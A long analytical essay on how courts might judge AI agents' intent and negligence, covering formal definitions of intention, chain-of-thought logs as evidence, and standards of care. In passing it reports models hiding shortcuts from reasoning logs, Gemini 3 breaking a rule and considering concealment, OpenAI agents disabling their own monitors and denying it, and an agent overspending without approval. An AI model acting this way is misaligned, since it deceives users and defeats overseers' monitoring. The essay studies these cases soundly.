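Nay also founded Norm Ai, which is building legal infrastructure for AI agents and expects them to run much of the economy. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports average "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, averaged 7.39, while Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, averaged 9.48. Domain experts rated the models' behaviour for autonomy, persistence, signals of assent or reliance, and departure from the original prompt in pursuit of an intelligible objective.

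The rise is plausible, since models have become much better at long tasks. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. If the scale runs to ten, a small model from early 2024 was already about three-quarters of the way up, and the scores compare AI models only with one another. A court would need to know how the same experts would score a simple automated script and a human purchasing clerk before it could say where on the scale intention begins. Norm Ai also has a commercial interest in the answer, because demand for its products depends on agents' conduct having legal consequences.

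Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a measure that stays closer to purpose. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of later consequences
- volition, which here means starting actions that no prompt asked for
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
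- coherence between means and ends

The overall score is the plain average of the five scores. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little oversight, and estimate its score at about 3.0, which is level 3.

All five dimensions describe how the system behaves, so this measure doesn't mix evidence with policy, as Gervais and Nay's factors do. It also includes foresight, which Gervais and Nay leave out even though legal knowledge depends on it. But averaging the scores can hide a complete lack of foresight. A system with full marks on the other four dimensions and zero for foresight averages 16 divided by 5, or 3.2. That puts it at level 3, the second highest, even though no court could find that such a system knew what would follow from its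 acts.

Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal that still needs validation, and they warn that human scorers may disagree and that a system may behave differently under evaluation. They designed it to help decide how much oversight a system needs, and a general score is reasonable for that purpose. A lawsuit, though, is about a particular act. An experienced human buyer would score very highly on planning and foresight, but this would not show that he was lying on a particular occasion.

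### What persistence leaves open

The argument from conduct is weakest when it moves from a general aim to a particular harm. A car's navigation system finds a new route to the same destination after every wrong turn. It persists and adapts, but nobody concludes that it was trying to send traffic past a particular school.

Suppose the purchasing agent's records show that it first asked the supplier for a volume discount, then offered faster payment, and cited the rival's offer only after both had failed. This is good evidence that it was trying to lower the price, but nobody disputes that, because the employee had told it to cut costs. The supplier has to prove that the agent knew there was no rival offer, and an agent that had honestly misread an old price list could have tried the same three things in the same order. Gervais and Nay's other factors do not distinguish a lying agent from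 a mistaken one either, because both have a broad mandate, write persuasive emails, and work in purchasing.

Evidence that the agent changed its behavior to protect the falsehood itself would be more useful. If the supplier asks to see the rival's offer, an agent that misread the list will probably forward the list, but an agent that forges a quotation is behaving like a person who knows that no offer exists. Formal definitions of intention are attempts to turn such comparisons into a general test.

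The record of the agent's actions may help even if the supplier never asked, because it can show which files the agent opened, what it searched for and what messages it received. If the old price list is in the record, the mistake is a credible explanation. If the agent never looked at anything from the rival, it made the price up.

Even then it may not have been lying. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false details with no source and no apparent aim. A pattern across many messages could help to distinguish hallucination from lying. If unsourced prices were equally likely to help or hurt the buyer, the chance that ten in a row would all help is one in 1,024. The real chance may be higher, because a model writing a request for a discount may produce a low figure just because it fits the text. Still, ten invented prices that all favour the buyer would be much better evidence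 of purpose than one.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many AI agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a deployer can keep it in a log. An investigator could use the log as evidence of intention, like a diary in a fraud case, but it may be unreliable. A model produces its reasoning by the same process as the rest of its text, and training can change what it writes about an act without changing the act.

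Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Both changes look like progress to someone who reads only the logs.

Invented figures show how much this could matter to a court. Suppose the model leaves 10 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned before the penalty and 40 per cent afterwards, and that an agent that took no shortcut never writes that it did. Before reading the log, a judge puts the probability of a shortcut at 50 per cent. Finding no admission lowers that to about 9 per cent if the 10 per cent rate applies, but only to about 29 per cent if the 40 per cent rate does. The same log is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence after the penalty, and the judge could not tell from the log which rate applied.

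A penalty can have this effect even if developers never apply it to the reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers gave a model access to a variable containing the correct answer and penalised it for using the phrase "ground truth" in its final output. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the answer from the variable. The researchers then based the penalty on a second language model's judgement of whether the output discussed reading the checking code, and again both the output and the reasoning mentioned it less. A developer that only trains its agent not to sound dishonest to customers might therefore remove signs of dishonesty from the agent's reasoning logs without changing its conduct.

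Developers have also exposed their models' reasoning to training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes, at least the second such incident. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several of its models. Its analyses showed no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models through their reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Such exposure is therefore a reason to examine a log more carefully, but it does not make the log worthless.

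Some logs contain what looks like direct evidence of intention. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes Google's Gemini 3 running an agent from an official tutorial when a tool returned an unexpected response. In its reasoning, the model recognised a clear rule and a way to comply with it, broke the rule anyway, and considered how to conceal this from the user. Plaintiffs in fraud cases rarely have such explicit written evidence of a human defendant's intent. But the model also reasoned about what evaluators could observe, and a model that does this may adjust what it writes for them.

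### If the log contains "I will mislead the supplier"

If an employee had written this sentence in a notebook a minute before sending the purchasing agent's email, the supplier would need little more evidence of intent. The sentence should count heavily against an AI agent too. In the experiment with the banned phrase, the penalty made the model less likely to mention what it was doing. Such a penalty gives a model no reason to describe misconduct it isn't committing, so an admission is better evidence of guilt than the lack of one is of innocence.

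A court would still have to check that the email matches the plan, because a model may write down a plan and then drop it. It should also confirm from the rest of the log that the agent had seen no rival offer. Finally, it should consider whether the agent took the exchange for a test or fiction, which could well happen if its developer had trained it on simulated negotiations.

If the deployer has kept enough of the agent's state, an expert can test whether the sentence influenced the email, which nobody can do with a diary. The expert deletes the sentence, runs the agent again from that point many times, and counts how often it sends the false quote. If the false quotes become rare, the sentence helped produce the email. If they are as common as before, the sentence probably did not drive the act, although it could still accurately describe what the agent was doing and its knowledge that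 the offer was false.

If the log contains nothing about misleading anyone, the supplier should not lose for that reason alone. The agent's searches and files then become the main evidence, and an invented price with no source still needs explaining.

Courts that relied heavily on written admissions would also give developers a reason to train models not to make them, and the same experiment suggests that this is easy to do, even by accident. Gervais and Nay's adverse inference could help if courts used it more narrowly than they propose. A deployer decides whether to record its agent's searches, files and messages, so courts can fairly hold missing records against the deployer. But the deployer has little control over whether the agent's reasoning mentions a lie. The developer knows more, and a court could order it to disclose whether it ever graded the model's reasoning during training.

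### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show that much can remain unclear even with good records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents working on internal coding tasks weakened systems that check whether AI models are acting against human wishes. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had not removed its monitor.

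A reasonable observer could easily call this deliberate. The agents noticed the safeguards, thought about them and acted against them. If a human employee had made the same false denial, it would look like an attempt to hide something he knew was wrong.

However, a person who honestly believes he has permission often lacks the guilty mind that an offence requires, even if the belief is careless. Morissette raised this kind of defence, saying he believed the government property was abandoned. If the agents' reasoning is accurate, they misread their instructions and did not set out to defeat the monitoring. The denial could also have been a bad summary of a long piece of work. If the reasoning is inaccurate, the supposed permission may be an excuse for something the agents were going to do anyway.

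OpenAI has not settled the question, but it suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard. Gervais and Nay count persistence as a sign of intention, while OpenAI offers it as an innocent explanation. The two uses are compatible, because the agents may have been intent on finishing their coding tasks and indifferent to the monitoring.

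The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. It can repeat a task hundreds of times with clearer instructions to see whether the behaviour stops, but the supplier in the purchasing agent's case has only one email and would need a court order to get more.

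## Formal definitions that separate aims from side effects

Rerunning an agent's task under changed conditions, as OpenAI can with its coding agents, helps identify the agent's aims only if someone has decided which change in behaviour would reveal an aim. Several computer scientists have written definitions of intention that specify this change for a particular act and a particular result.

Most formal definitions of intention rest on the idea that an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had that result been certain to happen whatever it did. Suppose a man burned down his barn for the insurance money, knowing that his neighbour was trapped inside. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the barn alone if the insurer had been certain to pay anyway. The death was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire even if his neighbour had been certain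 to die regardless.

### A formula for intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this idea into a test using a causal model. A causal model is a list of variables, such as whether the barn burns and whether the insurer pays, with a rule for how each depends on the others. One can set a variable directly and work out what would follow, for example if the insurer paid while the barn was still standing.

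The test also needs the expected utility (EU) of each action. To calculate it, one multiplies the value the agent places on each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and adds up the results. Suppose the agent did *a* when it could have done *b*. It intended to affect a set of variables *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. In other words, once the agent is sure of getting *O*, the alternative is at least as good. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Fixing the insurance money is enough to stop the barn fire, so the neighbour's death drops out of the set.

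The formula uses a set of outcomes because an agent may have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both guests dead. He would plant it even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so testing each death alone would suggest he intended neither. If both were certain to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so testing the deaths together correctly shows that he intended both.

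### The purchasing agent in numbers

Suppose the purchasing agent can either ask honestly for a discount or claim falsely that a rival has offered 92 dollars a unit. One supplier in ten would cut its price to 92 dollars whichever message it received. The others would do so only if they believed the rival offer was real, and the false message convinces 80 per cent of suppliers. The agent values only the manufacturer's saving of 40,000 dollars.

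The honest message wins the discount 10 per cent of the time, so it is worth 4,000 dollars. The false one also works on 80 per cent of the remaining suppliers, so it succeeds 82 per cent of the time and is worth 32,800 dollars. An agent that cares only about the saving will therefore lie. The table shows what the honest message would be worth if one result were guaranteed to be the same as it would have been under the lie.

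| Result fixed | Value of the honest message | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 dollars | The agent prefers the lie, worth 32,800 dollars |
| The supplier's belief in the offer | 32,800 dollars | Intended, as a means |
| The price cut | 32,800 dollars | Intended, as the aim |
| The supplier's loss | 4,000 dollars | A side effect |

Suppose the supplier loses 40,000 dollars to a burst pipe instead of a price cut. The agent gains nothing from the flood and would still lie. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to software a test by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which gives the same answer. The test is whether the act would have failed if the result had not come about. The lie fails if the price stays at 100 dollars, but not if the supplier makes up its loss elsewhere.

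The formula does not separate the aim from the means. The price cut is the aim because the agent's payoff depends on it directly, while the belief is useful only because it leads to the price cut. The law usually treats both aims and means as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case about a man who bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption. The court found that he still intended to corrupt a public official.

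The conclusion about the loss is much less secure. Every dollar the manufacturer saves is a dollar the supplier loses, so a modeller could represent both with one variable, and the loss would then count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends to kill him if one variable covers both. They conclude that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. In a lawsuit, each side's expert would have a reason to choose variables that favor their client.

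The supplier does not need to win that argument to prove deceit. Under the legal test that Ashton quotes, the speaker must have intended the other side to act on the false statement, but need not have intended the resulting loss.

But deceit also requires knowledge, which the table leaves out. The numbers would be the same for an agent that had misread an old price list. An algorithm in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) therefore checks belief separately. It reports deception only if the speaker intends to influence the listener's decision, the listener believes a false statement, and the speaker does not believe it. The researchers tried it on two small games, in which a program can calculate each player's beliefs.

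An expert could rerun a purchasing agent's task with a reliable note that the rival has made no offer. An agent that had misread the list should then drop the claim, but one that was already lying should behave much as before, because the note adds no new information.

### Side effects that are almost certain

Ashton, a researcher at University College London, started from criminal law instead of philosophy, and under criminal law people can be held responsible for some side effects. His main example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Under the formula above, the passengers' deaths are a side effect. An English jury may still find that he intended them if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent, to distinguish it from direct intent, which covers aims and the means to them. Oblique intent is close to "knowledge" in the Model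 Penal Code.

A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), adds a formula for it. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these holds:

- P(side effect, given the action) > *C*
- P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > *C*

*C* is a threshold between 0 and 1, and a court that wanted virtual certainty would set it close to 1. The second line covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will certainly die if the plan succeeds.

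The same applies to the purchasing agent's lie. It causes a loss 82 per cent of the time, which is below a threshold of, say, 95 per cent. But the loss is certain if the agent gets its price cut, so the agent obliquely intends it. The agent also obliquely intends the loss when it sends the honest message, because a discount won honestly costs the supplier just as much. Oblique intent to cause loss therefore cannot distinguish fraud from hard bargaining.

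Ashton's definition of direct intent has a more serious problem. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its act could cause the result, and aimed at it. But the aim can be "implicit", which requires only that the agent could have done something it thought less likely to cause the result. The purchasing agent could have sent the honest message, which carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss instead of 82 per cent, so under this definition it directly intended the loss. The bomber also directly intended the deaths under this definition, because he could have left the bomb at home.

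Read literally, this clause counts very few effects as side effects and comes close to presuming that people intend whatever they can foresee. Ashton defends it as a description of what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. He also notes that a car that always chose the action least likely to cause harm might never leave the garage. It is better to treat a safer alternative as evidence of an aim, which a defendant can rebut, than as part of the definition of an aim.

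### Whose picture of the world counts

Under Ashton's scheme, a court needs two causal models. The agent's own model determines what it intended, directly or obliquely. For example, a bomber who unknowingly buys a fake bomb from the police still intends to destroy the plane, because he thinks the bomb will explode. The second model, which the outside world accepts as accurate by some benchmark, is needed to determine recklessness and negligence. It also guards against an agent that learns a convenient model in which its acts never seem to hurt anyone.

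Suppose the purchasing agent's own model gives the lie only a 5 per cent chance of being believed. By the model's estimate, the lie then has a 14.5 per cent chance of winning the discount, which makes it worth 5,800 dollars. The honest message is worth only 4,000 dollars, so the agent still lies and still intends to be believed. A result can be intended without being likely, just as an assassin who tries a very long shot intends to kill. But if the model puts the chance of belief at zero, the lie is worth no more than the honest message, and the calculation no longer yields an intention to be believed.

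Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by an objective standard. They would use the probabilities the agent should have had, as they would for a drunk driver who thinks he is safe or a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. Their degree of blameworthiness starts from how much the act raised the probability of the harm, and is reduced if the alternative would have been costly. Assume that both messages cost nothing to send. By the agent's own figures, which give the lie a 5 per cent chance of being believed, the lie raised the chance of a loss from 10 to 14.5 per cent, so its blameworthiness is 0.045. By the realistic figures, its blameworthiness is 0.72.

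A social standard can also enter a test of intention through the choice of alternatives. In one example, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep the shoes clean. He saves George. If the test compares this only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save George. If the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim, the morally better choice, he also counts as intending to spare his shoes. Changing the comparison changes the result, even though his beliefs and wishes stay the same.

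### Inferring intention from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of which particular outcome an agent intends. On that account, an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. Suppose the supplier occasionally holds a clearance sale at 90 dollars a unit, whatever anyone writes to it. Since 90 dollars is the best possible price, the account implies that the agent intends the sale, which it cannot influence, and not the price of 92 dollars that it lied to get.

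Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing a result only in the circumstances where the agent needed to act to bring it about. In the numerical example, the agent intentionally causes both the belief and the price cut in the 72 per cent of cases where the lie makes the difference. In the 10 per cent where the supplier would have cut its price anyway, the agent intentionally causes neither, even if the supplier believed the lie. This fits the rules on damages, since the lie cost those suppliers nothing. It fits less well with intention as a state of mind, because the agent could not tell which kind of supplier it was writing to.

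They also prove that a diagram can rule out some intentions without any probabilities. An agent can intend a result only if the result lies on a causal path from its decision to something it values. Here, that path runs from the message to the belief, then to the price cut, then to the saving. If the modeller draws the supplier's loss as a separate branch from the price cut, the loss leads to nothing the agent values, so the agent can't have intended it.

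The formula requires the agent's beliefs and values, which outsiders rarely know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. If *M* is the original situation, *M*\* is the same situation with the result guaranteed, and Γ is the agent's way of responding, the agent intended the result if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*\*)

with the same rule that nothing unnecessary may be fixed. They prove that this matches the version based on beliefs if the agent always chooses the best action, however the situation changes, and departs from its alternative only for a strictly higher payoff.

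### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help instead. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the definition, the model's first answer was intended to get him to seek help.

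In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana himself. It kept going when he mentioned an apple, so it had not intended to make him say "apple". They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It worked towards "monkey" first and moved on once he had said it, as an agent would if "monkey" were a means to "banana".

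The most instructive failure came when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

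Later work shows how easily a sentence can do this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move and added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. In the 201 cases they analysed, the model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70 per cent. At 95 per cent or more, it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time. Unlike a guaranteed result, the added sentence directed the model to a particular move, but the finding is still a good reason to distrust a single changed response.

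An expert testing the purchasing agent would therefore need a control. Suppose the agent cites a false offer in 80 of 100 runs. In a second set of runs, the expert adds a note that the supplier has signed at 92 dollars and will not go lower. In a third set, the expert instead adds a similar note that the supplier has fixed the delivery date. If the false offers fall to 5 with the price note but only to 75 with the delivery note, price was very probably the reason for the lie. The price note must rule out a further cut. If it said only that the supplier had agreed to 92 dollars, the agent might invent an offer of 88 to get a lower price, and the expert could wrongly conclude that price was not its aim.

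The expert also has to decide what counts as a changed response, because a language model rarely writes the same email twice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that compares meanings by sorting the agent's actual message into a category, such as "cites a rival offer". The method infers which unobserved factors could have produced that category, then applies them to the changed situation to predict what the agent would have done on that occasion. In a lawsuit about one email, this prediction is more useful than an average over many newly generated emails.

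Another useful test is to change what the listener knows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of open-weight models. Some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would make it so. Other tests gave direct evidence that the listener's knowledge could affect whether a model preferred to deceive. If the purchasing agent stops inventing offers when the supplier can see the rival's prices, it was probably relying on the supplier to believe them.

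A good method should allow for cases that stay unclear. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a method that calculates an "intention quotient" for an agent's conduct and measures how much agency it had. If the quotient falls between two thresholds, or the agency measure is too low, the method reports insufficient evidence and generates similar scenarios to test. It stops when it can reach a conclusion or hits a preset limit.

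### Unknown and shifting goals

Ward and colleagues' proof covers only agents that always choose the best action, which language models do not always do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most fell short. Models have improved a great deal since, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) still found an agent sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. It also warns that a lack of ability can look like the lack of a goal. For example, a purchasing agent that goes on lying after the price is settled may have overlooked the note.

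The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything can count as a perfectly rational agent if its goal ranks all outcomes equally. More realistic goals can also change which effects count as intended. Suppose the developer trained the purchasing agent on ratings of how convincing its messages were, and it now values being believed for its own sake. It would lie even if the price cut were certain, so the supplier's belief is the aim and the price cut is a side effect, although the email and the supplier's loss are the same.

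The supplier's claim would survive under Ashton's definition of oblique intent. In the example, every supplier that believes the lie cuts its price, so the agent obliquely intends the cut. Ashton cites a legal writer's view that this is enough for deceit, because the speaker need only know that the other side will almost certainly act on the statement.

The context a test creates may also change the model's goals and beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An added note about the supplier might change what the agent believes, or it might lead the agent to play a ruthless buyer in a fictional scene. It is hard to tell from the reply which has happened, and the test reveals something about the original email only in the first case.

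### Several agents at once

Suppose the manufacturer runs two purchasing agents, and both send the supplier the same false claim. Either message alone would convince every supplier that can be convinced. If one agent switched to the honest message while the other kept lying, the manufacturer would still expect to save 32,800 dollars. Since removing either lie alone changes nothing, neither agent intended the price cut under the test. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes the same kind of gap for moral responsibility, where a group causes a harm that no member could have prevented alone.

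Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating such a group as a single agent when measuring blame. Their example is fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, although none could have saved it alone. Applying the same approach to intention solves the problem of the two lies. If both agents had been honest, the expected saving would have been 4,000 dollars, so together they lied to get the price cut.

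A court would still need a reason to treat the agents as one. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a single agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They apply this test to a common machine-learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. The two together pursue the reward, although neither does so alone.

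A deployer could build a purchasing system in the same way, with one agent that writes emails to earn high scores and another that scores them by the discount they are likely to win. If the agents are tested separately, the writer intends only a high score and the scorer only an accurate forecast, but if they are tested as one system, they intend both the price cut and the false belief that produces it. If courts tested only the separate parts, a company could avoid a finding of intent by dividing the work between two programs.

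## Choosing the yardstick: reasonable person, professional or AI

A court that applies an objective standard must decide whose conduct to compare an AI agent's with, though it doesn't have to work out the agent's aims. Legal writers have proposed an ordinary person, a skilled professional, another AI system, and the company that built or deployed the agent. The choice can decide a case, because a mistake that no person would make may be common among AI systems.

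### An ordinary person

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. He argued that he was not intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court held him to the care of a person of ordinary prudence.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, applies the same reasoning to software. Rane argues that AI models' known tendency to behave erratically at times does not excuse the people behind them, just as a lack of intelligence did not excuse the owner of the haystack. An AI system should behave at least as well as a reasonable human doing the same job. This is a higher standard than average behaviour, since the average driver occasionally texts at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do.

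Rane thinks the type of error matters as well as the number, because people can understand and work around the kinds of mistakes other people make. The proposal is mainly a goal for AI researchers and does not set out who should pay, although the business involved usually bears the cost in the cases Rane discusses. As AI systems improve, the human standard remains a minimum.

Britain has a similar minimum for self-driving cars. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the Automated Vehicles Act calls for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

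Comparing an AI with a human driver in a single crash depends heavily on when the comparison starts. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* gives the company's model-based estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6.

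On this comparison, the software did better than a reasonable person. But the incident happened during morning drop-off, and Education Week (2026) reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. If the car had been going 10 miles an hour and braked just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her.

### A skilled professional

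An ordinary person is a poor comparison for work that takes training, so the law expects more of people with special skills. Mukherjee and Chang would hold AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. A court could also apply a professional standard to the agent's own work, for example by comparing an AI purchasing agent with an experienced buyer. The company behind the agent would then pay for errors that a competent buyer would have avoided.

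*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out a difficulty with this. Under US agency law, human agents must show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills they have. Applied to software, the rule suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for one field than for a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies whose products are less reliable. A court could remove this incentive by basing the standard on the job the agent is used for. If a deployer sells a general-purpose model as a purchasing tool, the model should meet the same standard as an agent built for purchasing.

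*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the professional standard of competence also shifts as a profession adopts tools such as AI. Regulators already penalise some companies for lacking adequate automated systems, as in the cases the paper cites against Westpac, an Australian bank, and Crown, a casino operator.

### Another AI system

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) starts from an imbalance in US law. A human driver is liable for injuring someone only if he was careless, but the supplier of software that does the same driving is probably strictly liable. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with safer software may therefore cause fewer injuries but create more liability.

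Abbott would change the law in two stages. In the first, a supplier that proves its software is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence. The court would compare what the software did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of how well the supplier had designed it. The supplier would still pay any damages, because software owns nothing.

Later, when the software is safer than people and practical to use, the "reasonable computer" would become the standard for humans too. Suppose a driver doing 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Courts would eventually compare AI systems with each other, so a self-driving Audi could be judged against the stopping distance of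 a self-driving Volvo. The standard would become stricter with every improvement. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, average or safest technology. He makes the same case for AI in general in a chapter of his later book, *Reasonable Robots* (2020).

Abbott insists on comparing the person's act with what the AI would have done, rather than judging the earlier decision not to automate. A self-driving car might be ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice. Suppose a woman drives herself, skids on black ice and hits someone. She is liable if the court decides that a reasonable person would have let the safer car drive. Under Abbott's approach, the court considers how the car would have handled that patch of ice, and she is probably not liable because the car would probably have skidded too.

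In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), Karni Chagal-Feferkorn addresses a similar imbalance. Different rules apply to a doctor and a program that give a patient the same wrong diagnosis. Her "reasonable algorithm" standard would work much like the standard for a reasonable person or professional. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021) turns it into a concrete test that allows for the different strengths and weaknesses of humans and algorithms. This suits a program that never gets tired but can misread an image in ways no doctor would. The victim also needs a rule that makes a company liable for the algorithm.

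*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that humans alone set too low a bar, while many fields have too few AI systems to compare with each other. It proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same activity. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*), Diamantis accepted that a company whose system causes injuries less often than that rate would owe nothing, even if the system malfunctioned and killed someone.

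*Just Strict Liability* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that even a reasonable decision to hand a task to a machine can wrong the people the machine hurts, if it cannot perceive or act as a human would, and that those people should be compensated.

### The developer or deployer

A court can also leave the agent's performance aside and judge the company. Despite its name, the "Reasonable Agent Standard" that Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes is a duty on developers. They would have to build in four safeguards:

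- confirmation from the user before any high-risk act
- clear information about sources and uncertainty
- checks during a task that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident records

One of Yao's cases illustrates the first safeguard. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. A spending cap or a request for approval would have prevented this. Yao would consider holding the developer, the toolmaker or the deployer liable for omitting such limits, and would reduce a user's claim if the user had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority.

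A review in the online journal Jotwell of work by the legal scholar Bryan Choi explains that a jury decides how much care is enough under the ordinary standard, while the profession decides under a professional standard. Under a professional standard, courts would enforce the customary practices of AI developers. That would help engineers who want their employers to follow good practice, but a whole industry can be careless. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held that following the customs of ophthalmology did not protect doctors who had not tested for glaucoma.

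### Half the errors, but some very strange ones

Suppose an AI system checks X-rays for fractures. In every 10,000 scans, radiologists make 200 errors and the system makes 100. Ninety of its errors are faint fractures that a careful radiologist might also miss. The other ten are bones broken clean through, which no radiologist would miss. The system misses them because of a small metal marker in the image. A rival system catches 60 of the 90 faint fractures but misses the same ten clean breaks for the same reason, so it makes 40 errors.

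| Comparison | Clean break missed | Faint fracture missed | Errors the supplier pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, same scan | Careless if an untrained adult could see it | Not careless | At most 10 |
| Radiologist, same scan | Careless | Not careless | 10 |
| Rival AI system, same scan | Not careless | Careless if the rival would have caught it | 60 |
| Combined record of humans and AI | Not careless | Not careless | 0, while the system beats the combined rate |
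| Reasonable developer or deployer | Careless if proper testing or a second reader would have caught it | The same | Depends on the safeguards |

Judging the system against a radiologist and judging it against a rival system lead to opposite results on the clean breaks and on most of the faint fractures. Abbott's first stage considers both the system's record and the individual scan. Because the system has half the radiologists' error rate, its supplier avoids strict liability but still pays for the ten clean breaks.

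Under Diamantis's standard, the result depends on what share of the scans each reader handles. If radiologists read 90 per cent and the system reads the rest, the combined rate is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190 errors per 10,000. The system's rate of 100 is below that, so its supplier pays nothing. If the radiologists' share falls to 10 per cent and the two AI systems split the rest equally, the combined rate drops to 20 + 45 + 18 = 83. The original system still makes 100 errors per 10,000, but this is now above the combined rate, so the system is negligent and its supplier is liable for all of its errors.

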